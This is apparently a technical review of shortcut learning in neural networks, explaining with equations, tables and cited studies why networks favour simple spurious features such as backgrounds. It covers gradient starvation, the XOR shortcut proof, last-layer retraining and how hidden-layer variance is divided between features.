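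| Noise variance $\sigma^2$ | Final weight on the background | Final weight on the bird |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.043 | 0.952 |
| 0.1 | 0.225 | 0.725 |
| 0.5 | 0.313 | 0.479 |

When there is little noise, the network can identify the bird accurately and nearly ignores the background, but when there is a lot, the background provides useful extra evidence. At $\sigma^2 = 0.5$, a classifier that used only the bird would misclassify 7.9% of images. The trained network misclassifies 4.1% of images like those in the training data, but 34% of images with mismatched backgrounds.

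Lim and colleagues saw the same dependence on noise in a small nonlinear network with four clusters of points in two dimensions. Changing the clusters' relative sizes moved the decision boundary only when they were widely spread. They also tested the theory that shortcuts persist because the usual loss function, cross-entropy, keeps rewarding a larger margin between the classes. Networks still favoured the larger clusters when the researchers penalised large outputs or trained with squared error, so margins can't be the only cause.

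### Measurements on images

To apply the theory to real networks, Lim and colleagues measured how well a set of labels $g$ lines up with the top eigenvectors of a network's current kernel:

$$A(K,g) = \frac{g^\top K g}{\|g\|^2\,\|K\|_F},$$

where $\|K\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. They call this quantity availability, and it can't exceed 1. They compared the true labels with "shortcut labels" after 1,000 training steps, using 500 training images at a time.

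The clearest difference was on Colored-MNIST, where the task was to tell digits 0–4 from digits 5–9 and the digit's colour matched the answer 95% of the time. Availability was 0.098 higher for colour than for the true label, with a spread of 0.013 over five runs. The network's answers on test images matched colour better than the true label only early in training. Its final test accuracy was still lower than on ordinary MNIST, at about 92% compared with more than 98%.

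The differences were much smaller on photographs. On Waterbirds, the shortcut label's advantage was 0.015 with a spread of 0.045 under the usual cross-entropy loss, and 0.018 with a spread of 0.008 under squared error. The advantage was also about 0.02 on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which the task is to recognise blond hair and most blond people are women.

The labels used for photographs make these results hard to interpret. The researchers gave each combination of features the label that the trained network usually predicted for it. On Waterbirds, the resulting label is "waterbird" only for waterbirds on water, because the network recognised just 47% of the waterbirds on land. This label is not the background label, and it differs from the true label only for the 56 waterbirds on land among the 4,795 training images, so a large gap in availability was unlikely.

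When Lim and colleagues tested the background label on a version of the dataset with smaller birds, using a network trained from scratch, it had lower availability than the true label. The network first classified every image as a landbird, because most of the images show landbirds, and learned the background later. Its final answers still followed the background more closely than the bird. A network may therefore start by learning something other than the shortcut or the intended feature, and a shortcut can dominate without being learned first.

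Other results fit the theory better. A larger patch in the corner of MNIST digits had higher availability, which agrees with the finding by Hermann and colleagues that models rely more on larger shapes. In a small convolutional network, the eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues responded mainly to the patch in MNIST and to the background in Waterbirds.

### When the shortcut starts ahead

In these linear examples, the leading eigenvectors of the kernel are also the leading eigenvectors of the input data. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* extends this to a wide two-layer network with ReLU units, the common nonlinear units that output zero for negative inputs. It approximates the kernel by a quadratic function and scales all $N$ inputs to length one. The largest angle $\Theta$ between the space of the kernel's top $r$ eigenvectors and the corresponding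 space for the matrix of inner products between inputs then satisfies

$$\sin\Theta \le \frac{3}{2\pi}\,\frac{1 + (N-1)\rho^2}{\delta},$$

where $\rho$ is the largest absolute inner product between two different inputs, and $\delta$ is the gap between the $r$-th eigenvalue of the input matrix and the next. If the gap is large enough, a wide network quickly learns whatever dominates the raw data.

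For photographs, the bound can easily be too loose to help. If two of 5,000 images are similar enough to have an inner product of 0.99, the bound rules nothing out unless the gap exceeds about 2,340, and the eigenvalues add up to only 5,000.

The paper also analyses the effect of adding random noise to the input matrix. If a feature contributes an eigenvalue $\beta$ and the noise has strength $\sigma$, the squared overlap between the feature's original eigenvector and the noisy one is close to $1 - \sigma^2/\beta^2$ when $\beta > \sigma$, and close to zero otherwise. At $\sigma = 1$, a shortcut with $\beta = 3$ has an overlap of 0.89 and an intended feature with $\beta = 1.5$ has 0.56. At $\sigma = 1.5$, the shortcut's overlap is 0.75 and the intended feature's is close to zero. In the paper's experiment on Colored-MNIST, the network learned colour rapidly and the digit became dominant later.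 Adding noise to the images increased the bias towards colour.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, give a simple condition for the shortcut to start ahead. They assume a very wide network with separate weights for the two features, and kernels in which the shortcut has strength $\beta_s$ and the intended feature $\beta_c$. If the shortcut agrees with the label in a fraction $\alpha$ of the examples, it initially grows faster when

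$$\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c.$$

The factor $2\alpha - 1$ appears because examples with a matching background push the shortcut's weights one way and mismatched examples push them the other way. To start ahead, the shortcut has to be only 11% stronger than the intended feature at $\alpha = 0.95$, but twice as strong at $\alpha = 0.75$. In the bird example, a feature's strength is the square of its size. A background three times as large as the bird starts ahead by 8.1 to 1, while one of equal size starts slightly behind, at 0.9 to 1.

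If the condition holds, training at first raises the expected loss on mismatched examples above $\log 2$, the loss of a network that gives both classes equal probability. Fazla and Hashemi also trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and tracked its outputs when given only the bird or only the background from images of landbirds on land. The outputs for the background converged much faster.

The condition describes only the start of training, and the theorem doesn't specify how long that lasts. Fazla and Hashemi also leave the strengths as unknown quantities, so someone with a new collection of photographs would need a way to measure them before using the inequality to predict which feature will be learned first.

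### Do linear networks prefer shortcuts?

Hermann and colleagues also published a kernel analysis, in which they proved that ReLU networks are biased towards the more available feature and linear networks are not. Their analysis seems to contradict the one by Lim and colleagues.

In their analysis, the data form two small, equally common clusters with means $\pm(\alpha_s\mu_s,\ \alpha_c\mu_c)$. As in their experiments, $\alpha$ is a feature's size in the input and $\mu$ sets its predictivity. They measure sensitivity to a feature by rescaling it slightly and calculating how much the shape of the network's output function changes.

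For a linear network it doesn't change at all. Two tiny clusters on opposite sides of the origin lie on a line, so the kernel has only one eigenfunction with a nonzero eigenvalue. Rescaling a feature multiplies the whole output by a constant, which leaves its shape alone. The ReLU kernel, which they also approximate by a quadratic function, has two such eigenfunctions, and rescaling a feature changes the mixture. The difference between the two sensitivities has the same sign as

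$$\alpha_s^2\mu_s^2 - \alpha_c^2\mu_c^2.$$

If the shortcut predicts the label correctly 85% of the time and the intended feature does so 90% of the time, the ReLU network is more sensitive to the shortcut once the shortcut is about 1.24 times as large as the intended feature. The formula gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size. The two sensitivities are identical up to the eighth derivative and differ only at the ninth.

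The two analyses ask different questions of different data:

| | Hermann and colleagues | Lim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Two small clusters of equal size | Several clusters of unequal size, with substantial noise |
| Possible advantage of the shortcut | Larger size in the input | Presence in most examples |
| Stage of training | After training | During and after training |
| What they measure | Effect of rescaling a feature | Learning speed and final weight of each eigenfunction |
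| Result for linear networks | No bias towards the larger feature | Preference for the larger clusters |

After training, a linear network reaches the best linear fit to its data. Doubling a feature and its noise has no effect on that fit, because the network can halve the corresponding weight, so size creates no lasting bias. But the best linear fit may use the background, as it does in the noisy bird example. Hermann and colleagues measure bias against the optimal classifier in their experiments, and by that standard the weight of 0.313 on the background is not bias. It is a sensible use of the training data, though it fails when the backgrounds change.

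A feature's size affects how quickly a linear network learns it. The kernel's eigenvalue for a feature grows with the square of the feature's size, so if two uncorrelated features differ only in size and one is 64 times as large, its eigenvalue is 4,096 times as large. If training stops early, the network can therefore rely heavily on the larger feature, even though it would not if fully trained.

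### What a fixed kernel leaves out

These kernel results about learning speed all assume that training leaves the kernel unchanged. In real networks, training changes the hidden layers and therefore which features the network can easily use. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) points out that some functions are unlearnable with a fixed kernel but learnable when the features can change. The XOR task is a useful test case because its intended feature depends on two inputs jointly, and neither input is informative alone.

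A fixed kernel also can't explain why a shortcut would take up more of the variance in the activations. In the infinitely wide limit, the activations hardly move during training, so each feature's share of the variance stays close to its value at random initialization. The linear network of Saxe and colleagues is more useful because its hidden layer changes during training, and stronger modes end up with more of the variance.

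The kernel also depends on the starting weights, so a feature that is hard for one network may be easy for another that has already learned it. Lim and colleagues trained ResNet-18 to distinguish dogs from cats using images in which the animal's colour matched the label 95% of the time. When the network started from random weights, it relied on colour, which had higher availability early and late in training. When it started from weights trained on ImageNet, which includes many dogs and cats, the true label had higher availability throughout, and the network relied on it more.

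### From one plateau to the next

A theory in which features change can start from the linear network. When $w_1 = w_2 = 0$, neither weight receives a gradient, but a small change in the right direction lowers the error. Such a point is called a saddle. Other saddles occur where the network has fully learned some modes and not started on others. A network with small starting weights stays near one saddle for a while, moves away along the fastest-growing mode and then approaches another. The error plateaus near each saddle. If the hidden layer has fewer units than there are modes, the network never learns the weakest modes.

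*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) extends this account to convolutional, ReLU and attention-based networks. A hidden unit whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero has no effect and receives no gradient. The best solution for a small network is therefore also a point of zero gradient for a larger one, if the extra units' weights are all zero. Two units with identical weights also receive identical gradients, so they keep acting as a single unit. Training can stay close to such a solution for a long time before another unit becomes useful.

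In this theory, a simple function is one that a network can express with few units. As training goes on, linear networks learn solutions of increasing rank, which means more modes. ReLU networks add kinks to their output function, convolutional networks add kernels (the small filters they slide across an image), and attention-based networks add attention heads. This suggests why Shah and colleagues' networks would learn a threshold before stripes, since a threshold needs no kinks and five alternating stripes need at least three.

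Zhang and colleagues also separate two causes of the plateaus. Plateaus can come from the data, when some directions correlate more strongly with the output than others, which leads to low-rank weights. They can also come from the starting weights, when some units happen to begin larger and grow first, which leads to only a few active units.

The theory is less complete for deep nonlinear networks. Bantzis and colleagues analysed how a deep ReLU network leaves its first saddle, where all weights are near zero. Along the fastest escape route, a single direction dominates the weights in later layers, and its dominance increases with depth. The guaranteed dominance grows as the fourth root of the layer number, so it only doubles between layer 1 and layer 16. They also found a simple dataset on which the first layer needs two directions from the beginning. They conjecture that the network then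 visits a series of increasingly complex saddles, and other researchers have observed several plateaus in such networks.

Learning a simple feature first can help a network learn a complicated one. *SGD Learning on Neural Networks* defines the "leap" of a function as, roughly, the largest number of new inputs that the network has to learn at once. The product $x_1x_2x_3$ has a leap of 3, but $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$ has a leap of 1, because each term adds only one new input. The paper conjectures that training time grows as $d^{\max(\text{leap},2)}$ for $d$ inputs, and proves a version of this for some functions and two-layer networks. With 100 inputs, that would be roughly ten thousand steps for the sum and a million for the product alone. Learning a shortcut such as the background doesn't help in this way unless the intended feature builds on it.

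The leap also explains why a parity feature is learned late despite its short description. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, studied parities of $k$ bits out of $D$, using an idealised learner that receives noisy gradients. After the learner has found the relevant bits, it can represent the answer with a number of hidden units proportional to $k$, however large $D$ is. Before that, the gradient contains almost no information about which bits to use. The learner needs either many different hidden units or many examples, and the product of the two has to grow roughly as $D^{k-1}$. For a parity of four bits, doubling the number of inputs multiplies this product by about eight but doesn't make the solution more complicated.

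## How a learned shortcut holds back the intended feature

A network that learns the background first could still learn the bird later. In the linear network of Saxe and colleagues it would, because each mode grows at its own rate, independently of the others. That model therefore can't explain why learning one feature would slow down another. The most complete proof so far is LaBonte and Muthukumar's *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, which follows a small nonlinear network from its random starting weights until it relies on the shortcut for nearly every answer.

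### A shortcut added to XOR

Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, all $+1$ or $-1$. The label is $y = -x_1x_2$, which is $+1$ when the first two numbers differ. This XOR rule is the intended feature. The third number, $x_3$, is the shortcut. It equals the label in a fraction $1-\lambda$ of the examples (the majority group) and has the opposite sign in the remaining $\lambda$ (the minority group). The other $d-3$ numbers are random noise.

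The network has one hidden layer of $p$ ReLU neurons:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p} a_j\max(0,\; w_j\cdot x).$$

At the start, each $w_j$ has length $\theta$ and a random direction, and each output weight $a_j$ is $\pm\theta$. SGD trains both layers together on the logistic loss. Every step uses a fresh batch of examples, so the network can't memorise them.

LaBonte and Muthukumar split each neuron's incoming weights into four parts:

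$$w = w_{\text{sig}} + w_{\text{opp}} + w_{\text{sp}} + w_\perp.$$

If the neuron's output weight is positive, the signal part $w_{\text{sig}}$ lies along $(1,-1)$ in the first two coordinates, because the inputs $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ have positive labels. The opposing part $w_{\text{opp}}$ lies along $(1,1)$ and pushes the output toward the wrong label. The two directions swap roles if the output weight is negative. The shortcut part $w_{\text{sp}}$ is the weight on $x_3$, and $w_\perp$ contains the weights on the noise. Four neurons with only signal parts are enough to compute XOR.

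### From a head start to suppression

Early in training the outputs are close to zero, so all examples have about the same influence. Each step then changes a neuron's weight on $x_3$ by about $\eta a(\tfrac12-\lambda)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, even if that weight is zero.

XOR has no such push, because a ReLU neuron can learn it only from inputs on which flipping both $x_1$ and $x_2$ would switch the neuron on or off. On all other inputs, the contributions from opposite pairs cancel. The number of useful inputs grows with the signal part, which starts at about $\theta/\sqrt d$, so the first push on the shortcut is roughly $\sqrt d$ times as strong as the first push towards XOR.

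Training then goes through three phases.

**Sign alignment.** Some neurons start with a shortcut weight of the wrong sign, such as a negative weight on $x_3$ when the output weight is positive. The push moves these weights through zero in about $\sqrt{\log d}/(\eta\sqrt d)$ steps, a tiny part of training.

**Exponential growth.** Once the signs agree, the two layers reinforce each other and the shortcut weight grows exponentially for about $\log\log d/\eta$ steps. By the end of this phase, the sign of the network's output equals $x_3$ on nearly every input. Nothing has suppressed XOR yet, and the signal part can grow by a similar percentage per step, but it started much smaller.

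**Suppression.** This phase takes up most of the training. The margin of an example is $y f(x)$, which is positive when the network is right. Since the network uses only $x_3$, the margin is about $+\gamma$ on majority examples and $-\gamma$ on minority examples, where $\gamma$ is roughly the average squared shortcut weight. The logistic loss multiplies each example's gradient by $\psi(-yf(x))$, where $\psi(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. The influence of a majority example therefore shrinks roughly as $e^{-\gamma}$. The shortcut weight now changes by about

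$$\eta\, w_{\text{sp}}\,\bigl(1-\lambda-\psi(\gamma)\bigr)$$

per step, so its growth slows as $\gamma$ increases. The limit that the proof places on the signal part's growth also shrinks as $e^{-\gamma}$.

A neuron also has trouble learning XOR when its weight on $x_3$ is much larger than its other weights. In that case, $x_3$ alone determines whether the neuron is on. Flipping $x_1$ and $x_2$ almost never switches the neuron, so it has hardly any inputs to learn XOR from.

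Minority examples could break this pattern. The network gets them wrong, so their gradients stay close to full strength and weaken the shortcut. The proof works only if there are too few of these examples to weaken it much.

### What the theorem establishes

The main theorem assumes that

$$\lambda \ll \frac{1}{\log d},$$

so the minority share has to vanish as the dimension grows. It also needs a small learning rate, small starting weights, a wide enough network and large batches. Then, with probability at least $1-d^{-C}$ for a large constant $C$, after about $\log(d)/\eta$ steps the accuracies on the two groups satisfy

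$$\text{Acc}_{\text{majority}} \ge 1-d^{-C}, \qquad \text{Acc}_{\text{minority}} \le d^{-C}.$$

In other words, the network gets nearly every majority example right and nearly every minority example wrong. An earlier theorem showed that the same kind of network learns XOR in about this many steps when there is no shortcut, so the shortcut is responsible for the failure. (If the starting weights are only moderately small, the new proof covers slightly fewer steps, by a factor of $\log\log d$.)

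The theorem describes the network at one point in training, so it doesn't show that the network would never learn XOR. It also doesn't cover a fixed minority share, such as the 5% in Waterbirds, because $1/\log d$ falls below any fixed number as $d$ grows. The condition on the minority share is needed only in the suppression phase, so the shortcut's head start also occurs with a fixed share.

### Gradient starvation

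The loss of gradient from majority examples is a case of gradient starvation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term to describe how a frequent feature slows the learning of a rarer one. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) developed the idea into a more general theory of features that predict the same label.

Suppose there are 1,000 bird images, and the background matches the bird in 950 of them. The network has learned nothing about the bird, so its output is $\gamma b$, where $b=\pm1$ is the background. Before training, $\gamma=0$ and every image has a gradient weight of 0.5 under the logistic loss. The loss is minimized at $\gamma=\log(950/50)=2.94$, where each matching image has a gradient weight of 0.05 and each mismatched image has a weight of 0.95.

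| | From 950 matching images | From 50 mismatched images | Total pull towards the bird | Total pull towards the background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 475 | 25 | 500 | 450 |
| After learning the background | 47.5 | 47.5 | 95 | 0 |

The two contributions add up for the bird but oppose each other for the background, so the background weight stops growing when they balance. By then, the pull towards the bird has fallen to 19% of its original value, and half of what remains comes from just 50 images.

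Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) derived the general formula in *Complexity Matters*. If part of a network has learned the best rule that uses only the shortcut, the gradient on the intended feature in the rest of the network is $4\lambda(1-\lambda)$ times what it would be if the shortcut were uncorrelated with the label. Squared error also gives 19% in the bird example, so this slowdown does not depend on the logistic loss.

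If there are no mismatched images, the background weight keeps growing, and the total pull towards the bird falls to 6.7 at $\gamma=5$ and 0.05 at $\gamma=10$. The network can have a large error on new images with unusual backgrounds and still receive almost no gradient to correct it.

Pezeshki and colleagues define starvation by its effect on the trained network. They consider very wide networks with a fixed kernel, where a "feature" is one of the kernel's perpendicular directions. If $s_1$ is the strength of one feature and $z_2^*$ is the trained network's response to another, the first starves the second when

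$$\frac{dz_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0.$$

They prove this inequality for two features trained with cross-entropy and weight decay, if the first is stronger and the examples couple the two weakly. This result goes further than the 19% calculation, which describes only a slowdown.

They also show the effect with points in a plane that form two interlocking crescents. A network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary between them. When the researchers moved the crescents slightly apart, so that a straight line could just separate them, the network learned a nearly straight boundary that passed very close to the points. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and the Adam optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

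If starvation is the cause, preventing large margins should help the network learn the second feature. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this by replacing weight decay with a penalty on the squared outputs. On a version of Colored MNIST where the link between colour and label reversed at test time, accuracy rose from 23.7% to 68.4%, compared with 73.0% for a network trained on greyscale digits. The penalised network had still learned colour. When tested on colour alone, it scored 9.4%, the same as the ordinary network. The penalty seems to have let the network learn shape as well, although the researchers used the test conditions to choose its strength.

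This form of starvation requires the features to share an output, so it doesn't arise when a network has separate outputs for the background and the bird.

### When XOR arrives late

With a fixed minority share, the shortcut in the XOR model stops growing at $\gamma^* = \log((1-\lambda)/\lambda)$, the same balance as in the bird example. Some gradient towards XOR always remains, so the network may eventually learn it. LaBonte and Muthukumar estimate how long this takes in an idealised model of a single neuron. While the signal part is small, it grows exponentially at the rate

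$$R = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\gamma^*,$$

and it overtakes the shortcut after a time of about $\log(\sqrt{\gamma^*}/\|w_{\text{sig}}\|)/R$, where $\|w_{\text{sig}}\|$ is its starting size and one unit of time is $1/\eta$ steps. For a starting size of 0.01, this gives:

| Minority share $\lambda$ | Gradient left for the intended feature | Time until XOR overtakes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | 13 |
| 5% | 19% | 18 |
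| 1% | 4.0% | 59 |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 404 |

The times are more useful for comparing minority shares than for predicting how long any particular network will take to learn. The idealised neuron contains both features and leaves out the switching problem, which would make XOR harder to learn in a neuron that the shortcut already controls.

LaBonte and Muthukumar simulated networks with 100 inputs and ten hidden neurons, and found that different neurons learned the shortcut and the intended feature, XOR. Neurons whose weights had a large signal component had a small shortcut component, and vice versa. When the minority share was large enough, the shortcut weights rose and then fell, and several neurons began to learn XOR around step 500. More neurons learned XOR when the minority share was larger. With a large enough share, the network eventually classified both groups perfectly but still kept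 the shortcut. There is no proof yet for a full network with a fixed minority share.

Qiu and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in 100-neuron networks trained on harder features. In one set of experiments, the shortcut was a parity of 4 bits and the intended feature a parity of 10. At the start of training, the gradient on the intended feature's bits is smaller than the gradient on the shortcut's bits by a factor of roughly $n^{(c-s)/2}$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $c$ and $s$ are the numbers of bits in the intended feature and the shortcut. The network learned the shortcut first and the intended feature much later. Even when the two agreed in 99% of examples, it eventually learned the intended feature perfectly.

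As the correlation strengthened, the delay changed little up to a threshold and then rose sharply. Even shortcuts almost as complicated as the intended feature caused a delay.

A shortcut can slow the learning of the intended feature before the network has fully learned the shortcut. Qiu and colleagues also used staircase functions, in which each term adds one input to the previous term. Networks learned parts of the shortcut and the intended feature at the same time, so there was no stage at which they had learned only the shortcut. The shortcut still slowed learning of the intended feature. Methods such as Just Train Twice, which look for minority examples among an early network's mistakes, identified the minority group poorly in this setting.

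### Why the shortcut stays

Once a network has learned the intended feature, the shortcut might seem to have no further use. Suppose the network's output is $\gamma_c c + \gamma_s b$, where $c$ is the bird and $b$ the background. The expected loss is

$$(1-\lambda)\log\bigl(1+e^{-(\gamma_c+\gamma_s)}\bigr) + \lambda\log\bigl(1+e^{-(\gamma_c-\gamma_s)}\bigr).$$

With $\lambda=0.05$, the best background weight is 2.94 when the bird weight is zero, 1.58 when the bird weight is 3, and about 1.47 when it is very large. Minimising this formula at any large, fixed bird weight therefore gives half the original background weight, although Qiu and colleagues write that it would go to zero in the limit. As long as the bird weight is finite, using the background slightly increases confidence on 95% of the images, so training doesn't remove the background weight.

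This fits their experiments, in which the shortcut remained readable when it agreed with the intended feature 90% of the time and faded when they agreed about 60% of the time. At 60%, the best shortcut weight starts at 0.41 and falls to 0.20. The same calculation suggests that starvation becomes milder over time. At $\lambda=0.05$, the gradient on the bird recovers from 19% to 44% of what it would be without the correlation.

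A small network that keeps the shortcut may never learn the intended feature. Qiu and colleagues proved that a neuron receives no gradient on the intended feature's inputs if its weight on each of the shortcut's inputs exceeds the sum of its weights on the intended ones. Such neurons can't learn the intended feature, and a small network may have too few others to learn it.

The learning rate may affect how permanent these neurons are. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) examined individual neurons in networks trained on Colored MNIST. Neurons that mostly responded to the digit's class nearly always continued to do so, while those that mostly responded to colour were less stable. With a high learning rate, a single large update could undo a neuron's growing response to colour. The paper attributes these updates to mistakes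 on examples whose colour didn't match the digit's class.

### Retraining only the last layer

A network may do poorly on minority examples because starvation stopped it from learning the intended feature, or because it learned the feature but its last layer gives the feature too little weight. In the second case, a new last layer should be able to use the feature.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested this in 2022. They trained a network as usual, discarded its last layer and trained a new one on a small set of images in which every combination of label and shortcut was equally common. The rest of the network stayed fixed. Accuracy on the worst combination rose on all four standard benchmarks:

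| Task | Shortcut | Standard training | New last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: type of bird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| CelebA: blond hair | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI: relation between two sentences | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments: toxic comments | Mentions of demographic groups | 55.6% | 70.1% |

On Waterbirds, this slightly exceeded the 91.4% from Sagawa and colleagues' Group DRO, which requires background labels for every training image. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, which is consistent with the new layer relying less on the background.

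All these networks were pretrained, but Kirichenko and colleagues also trained some from scratch on joined images like those of Shah and colleagues. The shortcut was again a zero or a one in the upper half. The intended feature, in the lower half, was a seven or a nine, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck, depending on the version. When the shortcut matched the label 95% or 99% of the time, a linear classifier could read the intended feature from the last convolutional layer almost as well as if the network had never seen the shortcut.

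When the match was perfect, the networks misclassified every example in their worst group. A linear classifier could still identify the lower digits and the clothes with high accuracy. It was less accurate on the cars and trucks, which are much harder to tell apart than a zero and a one. So this kind of suppression seems to require both a near-perfect shortcut and a large difference in difficulty.

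### What later tests found

Researchers then found that a new last layer sometimes helped even when its training data were as unbalanced as the original training set. That would be surprising if the benefit came from rebalancing the features. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested one explanation, that ordinary training pulls each class's activations towards their average and that retraining on new examples undoes the resulting bias. They found little sign of this during training of the usual length.

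They then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, keeping the amount of data fixed. A new last layer helped substantially only when it was trained on data that were better balanced than the original training set. Earlier gains without group labels had mostly come from procedures that improved the balance indirectly, for example by giving more weight to examples the original network got wrong.

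The same experiment is good evidence that the networks retained the intended feature. A network trained on unbalanced data, then given a new last layer trained at some ratio, did about as well on its worst group as a network trained entirely at that ratio. If the unbalanced data had seriously damaged the hidden layers, the second network should have done much better. But these networks were also pretrained, so the result may not apply to training from scratch.

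In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) got part of the benefit without balanced data. Before fitting a new last layer, they rescaled the activations so that every direction had the same variance. This raised accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds by 13.5 percentage points, so the bird was present in these activations too, and the fitting procedure had underused it. The usual penalty on large weights discourages the use of low-variance directions, which need larger weights to have the same effect on the output. In the toy layer where the background has nine times the variance of the bird, changing the output by the same typical amount incurs nine times the penalty through the bird direction. The rescaling made no significant difference on MultiNLI, where negation words may not be an especially simple feature.

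*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) tested last-layer retraining on medical data and found that it could improve accuracy on the worst group but left the model susceptible to shortcuts. Kirichenko and colleagues also tried to make an ImageNet classifier rely more on shape than on texture. When the two conflicted, the original network classified images by shape 21.4% of the time. Training a new last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%. Some information about shape was available to the last layer, but most of the improvement required changing the hidden layers.

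### When there is nothing to recover

The proof of suppression and the success of last-layer retraining are compatible because they describe different conditions. The XOR theorem applies to training with a vanishing minority share and a limited number of steps. Most of the retraining experiments have a minority of 1% to 5%, and many start from pretrained weights. A network with enough capacity can learn the intended feature from even a 1% minority if it trains for long enough. On real data, the number of minority examples probably matters as well as their share, because a network that sees the same 56 waterbirds on land many times can memorise them. Once memorised, those examples also stop contributing to the gradient. The XOR simulations and the main experiments by Qiu and colleagues avoid this by using new examples at every step.

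Even an imperfect shortcut can suppress the intended feature in a network's representation, as Hermann and Lampinen's probes showed on their small binary dataset. A better last layer may therefore not be enough, because the network may not contain the intended feature.

An interpretability method can find a learned XOR direction only if the network has learned one. At the end of the suppression phase in the XOR model, the activations depend almost entirely on $x_3$. Neither PCA nor a sparse autoencoder could recover a learned XOR direction from them, however many components it used, because training never produced one. If the network has instead learned XOR in a separate group of neurons, the direction exists and a method that misses it has failed. An unsuccessful search can't distinguish these cases. A linear probe trained on balanced examples can help, but its results should be compared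 with those of a probe on the untrained network, since a wide layer of random neurons can also make XOR partly readable.

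## Why the simple feature takes up more of the activation variance

Even when a network has learned both the shortcut and the intended feature, one can account for much more of the variance in its activations than the other. The linear network of Saxe and colleagues is a good place to start because its final state has an exact formula.

### Variance shares in a linear network

The learning equations for a mode's incoming weight $w_1$ and outgoing weight $w_2$ imply that $w_1^2$ and $w_2^2$ grow at the same rate, so the difference between them stays constant. If both weights start near zero, they end up nearly equal. Training brings their product to the mode's strength $s$, so each ends at about $\sqrt{s}$. Whitened inputs have a variance of 1 in every direction, which makes the mode's variance in the hidden layer

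$$w_1^2 = s.$$

Two modes with strengths of 3 and 1 therefore account for 75% and 25% of the hidden variance. They have equal variance in the input. In the output, where each mode's variance is $s^2$, their shares are 90% and 10%.

Nothing in the task forces this split. If a network doubles $w_1$ and halves $w_2$, its output stays the same but the mode's hidden variance quadruples. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, derived every pair of weight matrices that minimises the training error of a two-layer linear network. They found that the hidden activations can take almost any form that keeps the information the output needs. For example, these three networks compute the same function:

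| Strong mode: weights in, out | Weak mode: weights in, out | Strong mode's share of hidden variance | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.73, 1.73 | 1, 1 | 75% | 8 |
| 1, 3 | 1, 1 | 50% | 12 |
| 1, 3 | 3, 0.33 | 10% | 19.1 |

The balanced network in the top row has the smallest weights. Braun and colleagues proved that the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights always has hidden activations

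$$h = R\sqrt{S}\,V^\top x,$$

where the columns of $V$ are the modes' input directions, $S$ contains their strengths and $R$ is an arbitrary rotation or reflection. Weight decay penalises large weights, so it favours this solution, and training from small weights leads close to it anyway.

With whitened inputs and suitably scaled noise, the balanced network is also the most robust to noise in the weights. An error in an outgoing weight does more damage when the hidden activations are large, and an error in an incoming weight does more damage when the outgoing weights are large, so the most robust network keeps both small. The balanced network has no advantage when the noise is in the inputs, which affects all networks that compute the same function equally, and it has no advantage in error on new data.

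Nonlinear networks can also have different hidden activations and still behave the same way. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST, then altered its hidden activations for 1,024 images so that together they formed a picture of two elephants. The predicted class of every training image stayed the same. A feature's share of the variance therefore depends on which of the many networks with the same behaviour training produces, as well as on what the network computes.

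### What theory predicts for equally important outputs

Differences in strength can't explain why one feature has more hidden variance than another when a network must predict both equally well through separate outputs. For example, if the background and the bird each have their own output, vary independently, and are equally large in the input, their modes have equal strengths and equal hidden variance.

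A difference in input size does produce a gap in hidden variance. If the background is three times as large as the bird in the input, the network needs to multiply it by only 1/3 to output both at the same size. A balanced network does this with two weights of about 0.58. The background's hidden variance is then $(3\times0.58)^2$, or about 3, while the bird's is 1. The background again takes up 75% of the hidden variance and the bird 25%, although both outputs have the same variance.

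A difference in complexity is harder to analyse, because no linear network can compute a parity. One approach is to ignore the earlier layers and treat the last hidden layer's activations as numbers that training can choose freely. Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, solved this "unconstrained feature model" for squared error with a penalty $\lambda_H$ on the activations and a penalty $\lambda_W$ on the last layer's weights. If the targets are uncorrelated and the penalties are not too strong, their theorem implies that target $j$, with standard deviation $\sigma_j$, gets a hidden variance of

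$$\sqrt{\frac{\lambda_W}{\lambda_H}}\left(\sigma_j - \sqrt{\lambda_W\lambda_H}\right).$$

The formula does not depend on how hard the target is to compute, so two independent yes-or-no features, each present in half the examples, should get equal variance.

Andriopoulos and colleagues tested the model's other predictions on six regression datasets with one to three targets. After training with weight decay, nearly all the variance in the last hidden layer lay in as many directions as there were targets. This structure did not appear without weight decay, in which case the theory allows infinitely many solutions. Equal variance is therefore a useful baseline. If real networks depart from it, the cause must be something the model leaves out, such as how hard a feature is to compute or how training proceeds.

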